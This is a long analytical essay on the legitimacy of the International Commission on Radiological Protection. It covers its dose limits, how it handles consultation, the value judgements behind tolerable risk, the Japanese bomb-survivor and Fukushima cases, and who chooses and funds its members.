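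Defenders also value the ICRP's distance from governments that build bombs or reactors. In 1953 thousands of sheep died downwind of American bomb tests in Nevada, and the ranchers lost their lawsuit three years later after government experts blamed other causes. In 1982 the same judge ruled that the government had deceived the court, though an appeal court reversed that ruling. *Nuclear Power Reforms* makes the related complaint that President Trump's executive orders promise rigorous and transparent science while the White House steers agencies towards one side of the debate about radiation.

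No president can give the ICRP such an order. Some of its members work for governments, however, including the present chair, Werner Rühm, who is at Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection. The ICRP is independent of any single government, which still has value when that government is testing nuclear bombs, but it is not fully independent of governments in general.

### One standard, and the freedom to refuse it

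A welder who repairs reactors may work in three countries in a year, and each employer has to add the new radiation dose to those already on record. The total means little unless all three countries measure and weight doses the same way. Common standards matter for similar reasons when radioactive packages and contaminated food cross borders. According to a post on the Völkerrechtsblog, a site about international law, standards like the ICRP's bring national rules into line without the rigidity of a formal treaty.

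This argument is stronger for a common method than for a common limit. The United States and Europe have exchanged reactor parts, isotopes and specialists for decades despite having different yearly dose limits for workers, 50 mSv in the United States and 20 mSv in Europe.

Governments may also refuse the advice. The ICRP's charitable objects leave regulation to national bodies. This provision dates back at least to the constitution that the ICRP (1987) approved, which let those bodies write the rules "best suited to the needs of their individual countries". Defenders think this answers much of the complaint that the experts lack a mandate, because advice that governments can refuse takes no power away from voters.

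It may also explain the resilience that Serwer describes. A government that dislikes a treaty body can withdraw from it or block its appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Governments have no ICRP membership to withdraw from, so they have to dispute the number itself. The NRC had to do that in 2026, and found too little evidence for any alternative to the linear model.

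But a country's freedom to reject international limits matters little if nobody considers rejecting them. *The Dual Vulnerability of Transnational Science-Based Standards in the National Legal Order* (Kanetake, 2017) examines Japan after the atomic bombings and after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Kanetake finds that in both periods the government avoided political deliberation by stressing the scientific credibility of the international bodies. It presented the decision as scientifically settled, although the ICRP had left it to Japan.

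Governments are also free to disregard advice that isn't binding, and the people exposed may need protection from them. From the 1940s, American uranium miners, many of them Navajo, worked in badly ventilated tunnels full of radon, a radioactive gas. Radiation specialists discussed the problem in 1952, but the ICRP didn't publish its report on protection in mines until 1977. Hundreds of miners had died of lung cancer by the time Congress apologised and approved compensation in 1990. Most of the blame lies with the American authorities, who knew of the danger and left mine safety largely to the states. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the view that advice works better when it isn't binding.

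### The tightening of 1990

The defenders' best evidence that the ICRP follows the science is its decision in 1990 to lower the workers' limit to 20 mSv a year, which it had not expected to do. In 1974 its secretary, David Sowby, described a new way of deriving the limit, by calculating the radiation dose that carries the same risk as people accept in ordinary life and work. Sowby reported that the result for whole-body doses exactly equalled the limit of the previous two decades. The ICRP kept the limit at 50 mSv in 1977. According to Serwer, it thought its limits were adequate and perhaps too strict.

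Serwer traces the change of mind to the recalculated bomb doses and to a growing fear, among both specialists and the public, that long exposure to low doses causes cancer. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 mattered less than people's worry about what reactors released in normal operation.

The ICRP took its time over the new dose calculations, which scientists were already discussing in 1981. Before its members met at Como in September 1987, John Dunster, a British member of the Main Commission, asked employers for their views and also heard from the Trades Union Congress. At the meeting, the members discussed the results from Preston and Pierce and left the limits unchanged, although Friends of the Earth had campaigned for lower ones.

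In early 1990 the ICRP circulated a draft with the lower limit. The French authorities, whose country got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, replied that the change would disavow the old limit and frighten workers and the public. The Main Commission adopted the lower limit anyway.

The ICRP's decision to lower the limit is good evidence that it did not exist to serve nuclear governments, because it had a respectable excuse to wait and one of the most committed of those governments opposed the change. The decision is weaker evidence that independence makes experts respond quickly, since Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, whose members were appointed by ministers, had acted three years earlier. The cut was also slightly smaller than the rise in estimated risk.

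### Opening up the drafts

The ICRP used to write its recommendations in private, and it marked a November 1988 draft strictly confidential. It sent the early 1990 draft to many more outsiders than earlier ones, including a trade union federation, professional societies, national regulators and Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. Environmental groups also commented, and the replies ran to nearly 600 pages.

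Over the next decade outsiders began to influence the substance. In 1999 Roger Clarke, then the ICRP's chair, proposed a radical overhaul of how the system controls low doses. Nine national societies of radiation protection specialists criticised the idea. IRPA, their international association, discussed the results of a consultation with Clarke at a congress in Hiroshima, according to its *ICRP*. By 2003 the ICRP had decided against a radical revision. It put drafts of its next general recommendations online in 2004 and 2006. In January 2007 the NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, asked for a third round of consultation, but the Main Commission approved the text that March without one.

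According to the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, such openness had become necessary because people no longer accepted technical reasons alone as justification for radiation protection. Some critics also found the system too complex, or even incoherent. The agency held workshops in Villigen, Switzerland, in 1998 and 2001 on how to involve more people in decisions about radiation.

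In a 2018 report on the ethics of its system, the ICRP named four core values (doing good while avoiding harm, prudence, justice and dignity) and three procedural ones. It defined accountability as decision-makers answering for their actions to everyone likely to be affected, transparency as honest access to information about deliberations as well as decisions, and inclusiveness as giving all those concerned a chance to take part. The ICRP addressed these values to anyone who makes decisions about radiation, so critics can fairly hold the ICRP to them as well.

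The ICRP has been revising its 2007 general recommendations since 2021. In its annual report for 2025, the ICRP (2026) calls this work a central priority and sets no date for finishing it. At the end of 2025 it had 31 active task groups. One was reconsidering how to infer risk at low doses, another was reconsidering how to calculate the total harm from cancer, and Task Group 114 was reconsidering what makes a risk tolerable. In September 2025 the ICRP published a memorandum on the essentials of its system, and in October, 684 delegates attended its symposium in Abu Dhabi, in person or online.

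The ICRP now posts every draft report on its website for public comment. Industry is following the revision of the ICRP's recommendations closely. The World Nuclear Association's *The Need for a Robust Basis for Changes to Radiological Protection Recommendations* takes one of the ICRP's own principles, that any change in exposure should do more good than harm, and applies it to changes in the recommendations. By that standard, a change that could hurt industries that use radiation would need to bring a clear benefit to society.

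Anyone may comment in an ICRP consultation, but a useful comment on the calculation of cancer risk takes training and paid time, which companies, regulators and professional societies have and most people who live near a reactor lack. Consultation has probably made the ICRP more answerable to its own profession than to the public, and the Main Commission still decides alone what to do with the replies.

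### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

The ICRP's defenders argue that it does well on the consent of democratic states. States face no tariffs for ignoring its advice, so even a weak state consents fairly freely. But Buchanan and Keohane want consent to be ongoing, and suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty that established an institution. The ICRP has no such treaty. The nearest equivalent is when governments update the Basic Safety Standards or their own laws, when they can in principle choose a different number.

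Minimal moral acceptability is an easier test, because it concerns only the most basic human rights. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical problems in radiation protection* argues that radiation protection could do more for due process and consent, and should be more cautious about allowing workers higher doses than the public. These are serious complaints about justice, but Buchanan and Keohane deliberately ask for less than justice, arguing that people disagree about what it requires and need working institutions in the meantime. The ICRP could therefore pass their test even if it treats workers less well than it should.

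Defenders would also say that the ICRP passes the test of institutional integrity, since it promises recommendations grounded in science and broadly delivers them. The values it published in 2018 have made this test harder to pass, because outsiders can now compare its conduct with a longer list of promises. On comparative benefit, defenders point to a shared method and a pool of expertise that few countries could provide alone. Serwer's history covers a single successful regime, so it can't show whether some other arrangement could supply the same things.

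The ICRP's record on information is mixed. It publishes its reasoning, and it has capable outside critics in environmental groups, industry and national academies. Serwer credits their pressure with improving the limits. But for Buchanan and Keohane, accountability has three parts: standards to meet, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone who can penalise it if it does not. Governments can stop following the ICRP, and donors can stop paying, but nuclear workers and people who live near a plant can do neither. The ICRP therefore falls short of its own definition of accountability, which includes everyone its actions are likely to affect.

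### Harm that nobody can count, and acceptance without alternatives

A defence that rests on good results has to show some, and for low doses that is close to impossible. Suppose that a million people each receive an extra 1 mSv. On the ICRP's slope, about 50 of them will suffer serious harm. Some 200,000 will die of solid cancers anyway, if they die at the American rate of about 20%, and chance alone moves that total up or down by about 400. The extra cases grow in proportion to the number of people, N, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. For the harm to reach twice the variation,

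0.00005 × N ≥ 2 × √(N × 0.2 × 0.8)

which requires about 256 million people, all with the same extra dose and a cancer rate that researchers know perfectly in advance. If the ICRP had chosen a public limit of 2 mSv or half a millisievert, no count of cancers would be likely to reveal the difference.

Defenders can point instead to measured doses. UNSCEAR's figures put the average dose to monitored workers in the nuclear industry at about 4 mSv a year in the late 1970s and about 1 mSv in the early 2000s. If the linear model is right, this improvement has prevented cancers. It is less clear how much of it the ICRP caused. American plants also cut their average doses steeply over those decades, even though their limit stayed at 50 mSv a year. Better plant design and the rule about keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable probably did more than the ICRP's lower limit, though the ICRP can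 claim some credit for the rule.

Worldwide acceptance is weak evidence for a similar reason. Many governments may follow the ICRP because they have no alternative. A ministry with a handful of radiation specialists can't redo the analysis of the atomic bomb survivor data, and a minister who chose a different limit would have to defend it alone. The countries best able to work out their own limits have sometimes departed from the ICRP's, as Britain did in its 1987 advice and the United States has since 1991.

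The Soviet Union is the best counterexample, because it had the means and the motive to reject the ICRP's limit for workers. It had its own laboratories and weapons programme, and its officials treated the linear no-threshold model as taboo. It was also free to disagree with the West, and for much of the Cold War its limit for microwaves at work was about a thousandth of the American one. Yet its 1976 radiation rules adopted the ICRP's 50 mSv limit, at least on paper.

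A lack of alternatives can also count in the ICRP's favor. Buchanan and Keohane would relax their standard for an institution that has no feasible replacement, provided that going without it would be bad enough and that it has the means and the will to correct its faults. A country with X-ray machines and no radiation specialists is in roughly that position. It has good reason to use the ICRP's number, but its use of the number is very weak evidence that the number is right.

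## The case that tolerable risk is a political choice

A dose limit includes a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and nobody gave the ICRP a mandate to make that judgement. This objection to its authority would stand even if every member were honest and its estimate of the harm from radiation were exactly right.

### One risk estimate, three possible limits

Let k be the ICRP's estimate of the added risk of serious harm, about 5 in 100,000 per millisievert. Let R be the largest added risk that a society will allow a plant to impose on a neighbour in one year. The yearly limit L is then

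L = R / k

Scientists can estimate k by following people who received known doses, but such studies cannot determine R. Once k is fixed, the row of this table that becomes law depends only on R.

| Yearly limit | Added risk from one year at the limit | Added risk from seventy years at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mSv | 0.5 in 100,000 | 35 in 100,000 |
| 1 mSv | 5 in 100,000 | 350 in 100,000 |
| 5 mSv | 25 in 100,000 | 1,750 in 100,000 |

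Official bodies have used all three figures. The ICRP moved from 5 mSv to 1 mSv in 1985. WHO uses 0.1 mSv for the radioactivity in a year's drinking water, although that covers only one source, not the total. The European Committee on Radiation Risk (ECRR), a self-appointed rival of the ICRP, wants 0.1 mSv for the total. It reaches that figure by disputing k, but someone who accepted the ICRP's k could want the same limit simply because they thought 5 in 100,000 was too high a risk to impose on a power station's neighbours.

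Sensible people could defend any of the three. A supporter of 5 mSv can point out that natural doses vary by several millisieverts from place to place, and that hardly anyone moves house because of it. A supporter of 0.1 mSv can answer that nobody profits from exposing people to natural radiation. Machiko Kanetake, in *The Dual Vulnerability of Transnational Science-Based Standards in the National Legal Order*, adds that the people who benefit from nuclear power may not be the ones most at risk from it. More data on the atomic bomb survivors would not settle such disagreements.

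The ICRP has at times said openly that it made the choice itself. In recommendations revised in 1962, which Kanetake quotes, it said it had balanced the risk of exposure against the benefit "as far as possible" and judged that the burden of a permitted genetic dose (the dose to a population's reproductive cells) would be tolerable given the benefits it expected from atomic energy. Geneticists could estimate the burden, but they had no special knowledge of what atomic energy was worth to a country. The ICRP conceded in the same document that the balance would vary between countries and that each country would make the final decision.

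The ICRP has since changed how it strikes that balance. According to Kanetake, it first favoured the benefit to society as a whole and later, especially from 1990, put more weight on protecting the individual. This is a change of moral outlook, and although many people would welcome it, the Main Commission could adopt it without anyone else's vote.

### Questions that scientists can ask but not answer

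Alvin Weinberg was a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a major American centre of reactor research. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he coined the word "trans-science" for questions that people can state in scientific terms but scientists cannot answer. His leading example was low-dose radiation.

In mice, a dose of about 300 mSv doubles the natural rate of mutation. If the effect is proportional to dose, 1.5 mSv would raise the rate by 0.5%. American standards then allowed a slightly higher yearly dose for groups of people near a nuclear plant. An experimenter would need about 8 billion mice to detect such a rise with 95% confidence, or 195 million to detect it with 60% confidence.

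The probability of a very rare accident is similarly hard to check. Engineers might calculate that a reactor has a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. To check this directly, they would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years, and even then they should expect only one accident.

Weinberg also counted questions of value as trans-scientific, which stretches the word a long way. A letter published in reply in the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, described the idea as useful but argued for separating questions that scientists can never answer from those they cannot answer yet. This distinction matters for dose limits. If biologists found a mark that radiation leaves in the tumours it causes, they could count those tumours directly. Estimating k would then become an ordinary research problem, but R would remain as open as before.

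Weinberg wanted scientists to settle whatever they could by their usual methods. For the remaining factual questions, he favoured formal hearings with cross-examination, which would push experts to admit the limits of their knowledge. In the dispute over Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimates, neither side had been quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved. Weinberg thought the decision must be political where people disagree about values.

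The concession is notable because Weinberg headed a nuclear laboratory. He expected public debate to make unlikely accidents sound plausible, and noted that American designers had responded by adding one safety system after another. Yet he considered the extra safety an advantage and gave the public some of the credit. Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, had until shortly before he wrote built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells.

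Engineers can make a dispute over limits matter less, as they did by building reactors that could meet the much lower design targets of 1971. People who live near a normally running plant today would notice little practical difference between a limit of 1 mSv and one of 5 mSv, because operators keep doses far below both. The level of risk chosen as tolerable matters much more to the workers with the highest doses and to people whose land an accident has contaminated.

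### Value judgements inside the risk estimate

So far k has counted as pure science. Some philosophers deny even that, using an argument about what Carl Hempel called "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The best-known version is in Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argues that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

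Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* sets out the argument in numbered steps. The key step is the claim that scientists cannot decide whether a probability is high enough without making a value judgement. If that claim is true, scientists make value judgements as scientists, not merely as citizens.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000) extends the argument to laboratory work, using studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. The more doubtful cases a pathologist counts as tumours, the more dangerous dioxin looks. Douglas concludes that researchers can and should consider the consequences of error while doing the science, as well as when choosing a topic or applying a result.

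The ICRP's k includes a choice of this kind, because the ICRP halves the solid-cancer risk found at high doses. An American committee that reviewed much the same evidence in 2006 divided that risk by 1.5. With no reduction, k would be nearly twice as large, and the same R would give a public limit of just over half a millisievert. When the evidence allows several factors, a committee has to consider whether it would rather overstate or understate the risk, and either mistake has consequences. In the United States, officials who accepted that small doses are harmless could deregulate low-level waste and would owe less to soldiers and nuclear workers who later fell ill.

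ICNIRP made a more visible choice about magnetic fields from power lines, for which it set a level of 100 microtesla in 1998. *Not Entirely Reliable* (Doménech Pascual, 2013) recounts that several studies then linked long exposure to only 0.3 or 0.4 microtesla with a substantially higher risk of childhood leukaemia, in some cases double. In 2002 WHO's cancer agency classed such fields as possibly carcinogenic. ICNIRP replied that bias, confounding and chance could explain the results, that nobody had found a mechanism, and that it based its limits on established effects alone. In 2010 it doubled the level to 200 microtesla.

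ICNIRP counts only established effects, so it accepts a greater chance of missing a real cancer risk in order to avoid needless restrictions. That is also a policy choice, even though ICNIRP may well be right about leukaemia. For radio waves and similar fields, its 1998 guidelines divided the exposure at which harm begins by 10 for workers and by 50 for the public. ICNIRP admitted that it lacked the data to give those safety factors a rigorous basis.

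### Reporting the uncertainty and leaving the choice to others

Richard Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner. If accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, Jeffrey argued, scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and let other people act on it, because one estimate may serve many decisions and a mistake will have different consequences in each. Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), adds that scientists can hedge their findings, for example by giving a range, until nobody could reasonably doubt them.

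For radiation, this would mean publishing a range for k and stopping there. UNSCEAR already works roughly this way.

Rudner anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), grants that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's reasoning but defends the conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These scientists have to put their findings into a form that policymakers can use, which Steele argues requires value judgements. An adviser who has to reduce conflicting studies to a single slope, or to "low", "medium" or "high", must decide which way to round.

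Steele is probably right that some judgement always remains, but for radiation limits it matters less than the choice of R. If experts reported that k lies between 2.5 and 10 in 100,000 per millisievert, a government that tolerates an added risk of 5 in 100,000 a year could set its limit anywhere from 0.5 to 2 mSv, a fourfold range. The limits in the table above cover a fiftyfold range with k held constant. (The uncertainty about k is much larger if a threshold exists, because k would then be zero below it.) Experts could leave the choice of R to somebody else now, even though they cannot remove every value judgement from k.

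### Scientists who also write the rules

The legal scholar Oren Perez has studied why bodies like the ICRP find it hard to keep to one role. Ayal, Hareuveny and Perez (2013), in *Science, Politics and Transnational Regulation*, trace the instability noted in *The hybrid legal-scientific dynamic of transnational scientific institutions* to the different ways people organise research and rule-making. In research, many groups work in parallel, no one is in charge, and anybody with new evidence can reopen a question. A body that issues limits needs a hierarchy and a final text. It must stay open to correction to keep its scientific standing, but to be useful to regulators it must give them a number that doesn't keep changing.

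In 2004 the EU adopted a directive that limited workers' exposure to magnetic fields, based on ICNIRP's guidelines. Radiologists then warned that staff who stand beside an MRI scanner during a procedure could exceed those limits. The EU postponed the directive in 2008 and again in 2012, and in 2013 replaced it with one that exempts MRI under certain conditions. ICNIRP had derived its limits from biological effects, with a margin for caution. Whether that margin was worth giving up some medical procedures depended on medicine and money as well as biology, and ministers faced that question only after they had made the limits law.

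### The atomic bomb survivors in court

Kanetake uses the term "dual vulnerability" to mean that international radiation standards are open to scientific challenge because they impose order on uncertain evidence, and to political challenge because the people they affect had little part in making them. Kanetake argues that Japan's government invited both challenges by using the standards' scientific credibility to avoid a debate at home. The main evidence is a long series of Japanese lawsuits over compensation for survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

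Japan gives recognised survivors a health card and regular check-ups. Survivors whose illness the government certifies as an "atomic bomb disease" receive much more, including an allowance of about 1,200 dollars a month in 2014. To decide who qualified, the health ministry used DS86, the 1986 dose reconstruction behind the ICRP's risk estimates. Officials estimated a survivor's dose from their distance from the explosion. For Hiroshima, they assigned 50 rad (roughly 500 mSv) at 1.5 kilometres, 7 rad at 2 kilometres and 1 rad at 2.5 kilometres, and reduced the dose for people who had been inside buildings. They then compared the dose with a threshold for each disease, such as 5 rad for leukaemia.

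In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the ministry in the Matsuya case. The claimant was about 2.45 kilometres from the Nagasaki explosion when flying debris hit her head. The wound healed unusually slowly and she became partly paralysed. Her estimated dose was 2 to 3 rad, too low to qualify. The court accepted that DS86 was a good system, but held that its estimates still involved unknowns and that applying them mechanically did not necessarily explain her condition.

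The ministry responded in 2001 with a more elaborate calculation. For cancers it introduced a "probability of causation":

probability of causation = extra cancers due to radiation / all cancers among people with the same dose and history

Officials presumed that radiation had caused an illness if the probability of causation was above 50%. They made no such presumption below 10%, and they examined the cases in between one by one. Kanetake gives the example of a man who was ten when the bomb fell, received about 430 mSv and later developed stomach cancer. His probability of causation was about 3.5%, so he would probably have been turned away. At that probability, radiation caused about 35 of every 1,000 such cancers. Rejecting all 1,000 claims would deny compensation to those 35 people, while accepting them all would pay 965 people whose cancers had other causes. Epidemiologists can estimate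 how many people fall into each group, but they have no special standing to say which mistake lawmakers should prefer when they write a compensation law.

DS86 also had a gap, because its designers mainly wanted to measure the burst of radiation from the explosions. A woman named Ohe entered Hiroshima at 16, 13 days after the bombing, and spent a week helping survivors and disposing of bodies at a school 350 metres from the centre. She drank the tap water. She then suffered diarrhoea and hair loss and, from her late thirties, a series of cancers. The ministry estimated her dose from entering the city as zero and rejected her application twice.

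Ohe joined collective lawsuits that began in 2003 and eventually involved 306 plaintiffs in 17 district courts. In 2006 the Osaka court ruled for all nine of its plaintiffs and the Hiroshima court for all 41. In 2009 the Tokyo High Court held that the ministry's strict criteria defeated the purpose of the law, which was to compensate ageing survivors.

By then the ministry had largely given way. Under rules it issued in 2008, officials in principle certify any survivor with cancer or leukaemia who was within about 3.5 kilometres of the explosion, or who spent time near the centre soon afterwards. The share of health-card holders who were certified rose from 0.88% before the collective lawsuits to about 4.5% in 2014.

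These cases support the political half of Kanetake's argument better than the scientific half. The judges identified a real weakness in DS86, especially for people who breathed or swallowed fallout. But the 2008 rule is probably a worse guide to what caused a given cancer than the calculation it replaced, since most cancers among people who were 3.5 kilometres away were not caused by the bomb. The rule is easier to defend as a decision by Japan to be generous to old people whom it had long neglected, and the government could have put that choice to parliament years earlier. The rulings also provide little evidence about whether the ICRP's limits are sound, because the ministry was using averages for large populations to judge individual claims, and such averages are badly suited to that purpose.

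After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese government used 20 mSv a year to decide where people had to leave and which schools could open. This figure was within the ranges the ICRP recommends after an accident. Kanetake (2014), in *Transnational Science-Based Standards on Radiation*, points to a practical motive, since keeping to 1 mSv a year would probably have meant evacuating and compensating many more people.

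Fourteen children in Koriyama sued for schooling in places where their radiation dose would stay below 1 mSv a year. The Fukushima District Court refused in December 2011 because it saw no imminent danger to them, though it mentioned the ECRR's lower limit and criticism of how the ICRP treats radiation inside the body. An appeal failed in 2013. Japanese judges had previously overruled a formula for paying allowances, but neither court in this case would order the city to move its schoolchildren.

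### When legislatures leave the number alone

Defenders of the ICRP can argue that legislatures are free to refuse its advice, so one that chooses not to debate a limit has delegated the decision, much as it delegates the approval of medicines or the design of bridges. On this view, voters can punish the legislature if the results are bad.

Europe's limits for phone masts and power lines partly support the view that tolerable risk is a political choice. According to Doménech Pascual, six of 25 European states had limits stricter than ICNIRP's in 2002, and eleven of 28 did by 2008. Doménech Pascual argues that elected authorities are better placed than private scientific bodies like ICNIRP to manage such risks, because elected authorities need votes and have to give reasons. But the same figures also help ICNIRP's defenders, since its prestige did not stop eleven governments from deciding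 for themselves what risk was tolerable.

The reply works less well when ministers take part in a debate but avoid its subject. In 2011 and early 2012, ministers and officials spoke about the post-accident limits at many sittings of the Japanese parliament, and Kanetake lists a dozen at which they appealed to the ICRP or to international standards. The education minister, Yoshiaki Takagi, told one committee that the decision on schools was in accordance with the ICRP. This was a fair answer to doubts about the government's science, but many parents wanted to know why their children should bear that much risk. It can't have reassured them to learn later that power companies had paid travel costs for Japanese ICRP members.

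Delegation also requires a parliament to know what it is delegating. A parliament that tells its regulator how much risk to allow has made the choice itself and delegated only the calculations. The NRC's comparison with deaths in other industries at least let legislators see the risk they were accepting. If ministers copy a limit from the ICRP and nobody tells parliament what risk it implies, it is hard to say that parliament has agreed to that risk.

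The objection has its own weakness, because voting may not protect the people most at risk. Few people live beside a reactor, and a majority that wants cheap electricity could vote to expose them to more radiation. An ICRP limit might protect them better than one set by a parliament in which they are heavily outnumbered. Constitutional rights protect minorities in a similar way, but citizens or their representatives usually adopt a constitution, and no comparable act placed the ICRP's limits outside ordinary politics.

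*Regulatory decision-making in the context of uncertain standards* (2014), Perez's reply to Kanetake, puts the burden on the officials who receive expert advice. Perez argues that they need courage in Socrates' sense, which means justifying their choice morally, admitting how much they do not know and taking responsibility for the consequences. In Fukushima, a minister could have told parents that a year at 20 mSv would add a risk of about 100 in 100,000, and somewhat more for a child. The minister could also have said that evacuation was dangerous too, and that the government had weighed the two risks and chosen to keep the schools open. Parents might still have been furious, but they would have known who was responsible for the decision and which judgments they could dispute.

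## Who chooses the ICRP's members and who pays for its work

Other critics of the ICRP doubt its experts' impartiality because sitting members elect the new ones and nuclear companies provide some of its money. Nobody seriously disputes either fact, but it is much harder to tell whether the election method or the funding has ever changed a dose limit.

### Thirteen people who elect their successors

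Under the ICRP's *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2016), the Main Commission has at most thirteen members, who are the charity's trustees, and the existing trustees must pass a resolution to appoint each new one. They can also amend the constitution, by a three-quarters vote at a meeting or by unanimous written agreement. The ICRP (2025) called the Main Commission a "self-perpetuating board" when it announced the present members, and its critics describe it in similar terms.

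Under the ICRP's 2018 election rules, sitting members vote by secret ballot. At most nine of them may stand again, so a full commission of thirteen has to bring in at least four other people every four years. When all thirteen vote, seven votes pass a resolution, so the rules would let seven members who agreed with each other keep their own seats and pick the other six. There is no sign that such a bloc exists.

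The constitution sets no limit on how often a trustee may return. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees* page, the chair, Werner Rühm, has been a trustee since 2016 and four other current members since 2017. Those four will have served twelve years if they finish the present term in 2029. (The ICRP has to keep that page current, but it still lists Michiaki Kai, who left in June 2025, and omits Nobuhiko Ban, who joined the next day.)

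The 2018 rules let only sitting members nominate outsiders for the Main Commission. Anyone could nominate people for the four committees, but the ICRP never published the lists of nominees. Main Commission nominations seem to have opened up since. For the 2025 election, the ICRP (2024) invited nominations for the Main Commission and the committees together. It asked for two nominators, a profile and a short CV, and mentioned no restriction on who could nominate. But it didn't promise to publish the names, so outsiders can't tell whether the ICRP's critics were nominated but not elected, or were never nominated.

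Eight members returned in 2025 and five joined. All five newcomers had sat on ICRP committees in the previous term, according to the membership lists in the ICRP's 2024 annual report (ICRP, 2025). Most professional bodies promote people this way, and someone who has spent years drafting reports on radiation doses will know the work. But a scientist who thinks the whole system is misguided would probably have to win over the ICRP's insiders twice, first to get a committee seat and then to become a voting member.

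### Where the members come from

The table below counts each person once, using the country given in the ICRP's 2025 annual report for committee members and in the announcement of the Main Commission for its members. The four committee chairs also sit on the Main Commission, so the committee column leaves them out. The table counts Russia as part of Europe.

| Region | Main Commission | Committees | Total |
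|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| Asia | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| North America | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| South America | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Oceania | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 13 | 68 | 81 |

People from Britain, France, Japan and the United States hold 40 of the 81 elected seats, and all four countries have nuclear power stations. Nobody from Africa holds an elected seat, although Namibia is one of the world's largest uranium producers. The wider ICRP had about 360 members in 2024, not counting trainees, and five of them were from Africa.

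Members' employers matter more to the charge of bias than their nationalities do. By main recent post, five of the thirteen Main Commission members come from government agencies or regulators (in Germany, Britain, France, South Korea and Japan), six from universities or hospitals, and two from organisations close to the nuclear industry. Of those two, Senlin Liu is from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which belongs to the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, and Thierry Schneider has led CEPN, a French non-profit research centre whose members include the reactor operator EDF. No member comes from a trade union, a patients' group or an environmental organisation.

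This sorting is crude, because a professor may depend on industry grants and a regulator's scientist may be tougher on companies than a professor would be. In countries like France and China, where the state also owns the reactors, a government post does not guarantee distance from the industry. Still, the count suggests that the ICRP has its closest ties to states that use nuclear power and fewer direct ties to companies.

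The same count is harder for the committees, because the annual report lists their members without employers. Nobuyuki Hamada, a member of the committee on radiation effects, has long worked at the Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry, which Japanese power companies fund. But the committee also includes David Richardson, an American epidemiologist who led a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, published in 2023. The study found no sign that a given amount of radiation does less harm when people receive it in small doses. Dominique Laurier, who chairs the committee, was a co-author. If the ICRP accepted that result in full, it would have to stop halving the solid-cancer risk it finds at high doses, and its case for stricter limits would become much stronger. The presence of Richardson and Laurier on the committee that judges the evidence suggests that the ICRP is not trying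 to keep out researchers whose findings challenge its position.

### Who gives the money

The ICRP received C$1.24 million in 2024. Contributions made up 87% of this, and royalties on its publications made up most of the rest. Its accounts are in Canadian dollars because its secretariat is in Ottawa. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* page lists about £690,000 of income and £731,500 of spending for the same year. The ICRP spent more than it received for the third year running, and at the end of 2024 it had C$825,000 left, enough for about seven months of spending.

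The ICRP's income is very small for an organisation with so much influence. At ordinary wholesale prices, one large reactor earns about as much from selling electricity for a day as the ICRP receives in a year.

In 2022 donors gave C$760,743 in grants, which divide as follows.

| Source | Canadian dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National ministries, regulators and other public bodies | 475,740 | 63% |
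| Nuclear companies and their trade associations | 84,279 | 11% |
| IAEA | 64,522 | 8% |
| Japan NUS, a consultancy | 63,649 | 8% |
| Professional societies | 57,962 | 8% |
| Others | 14,591 | 2% |

Germany's environment ministry was the largest donor, with 21% of the total, followed by the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates. Japan NUS works for the nuclear sector among others, so it arguably belongs with the companies, which would bring their share to 19%. Even then, governments pay for most of the ICRP's work. This rebuts the simple claim that the industry owns it, but most of these governments also have reactors or an interest in someone else's.

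The companies' share had grown quickly. In 2021 the only plainly nuclear company or trade association among the donors was the American industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, which gave C$6,384. In 2022 the World Nuclear Association, the uranium miner Cameco and the reactor operators Bruce Power and Ontario Power Generation gave too. The timing looks bad because the ICRP had begun revising its general recommendations in 2021, but the reason may well be that it needed donors. Its royalties fell by a third between those two years, and about C$108,000 of other income, mostly pandemic wage support, ended. Two-thirds of the nuclear companies' money in 2022 came from firms in Canada, where the ICRP's secretariat works.

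The ICRP accepts contributions on the explicit condition that they cannot influence its programme of work or its choice of members. That is the right rule, but outsiders cannot check whether it is followed in choosing members, because the ballot is secret and the list of candidates is private. Some donors are also members' employers. The German environment ministry oversees the agency where Rühm works. In 2022, CEPN gave C$5,542 and the French institute that then employed Laurier gave C$35,000. A donation as small as CEPN's is very unlikely to have bought Schneider a seat, but the overlap means that the ICRP depends on a fairly small circle of organisations for both its people and its money.

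Donors can put their views to the ICRP without paying for the opportunity. In October 2024 and September 2025, the ICRP held joint workshops with the World Nuclear Association on how the ICRP's system of radiological protection could support sustainable development. Its list of events for 2025 includes none held jointly with a union or an environmental group. All of these groups may comment on a published draft, but a two-day workshop is a much better place to explain what a new rule would cost.

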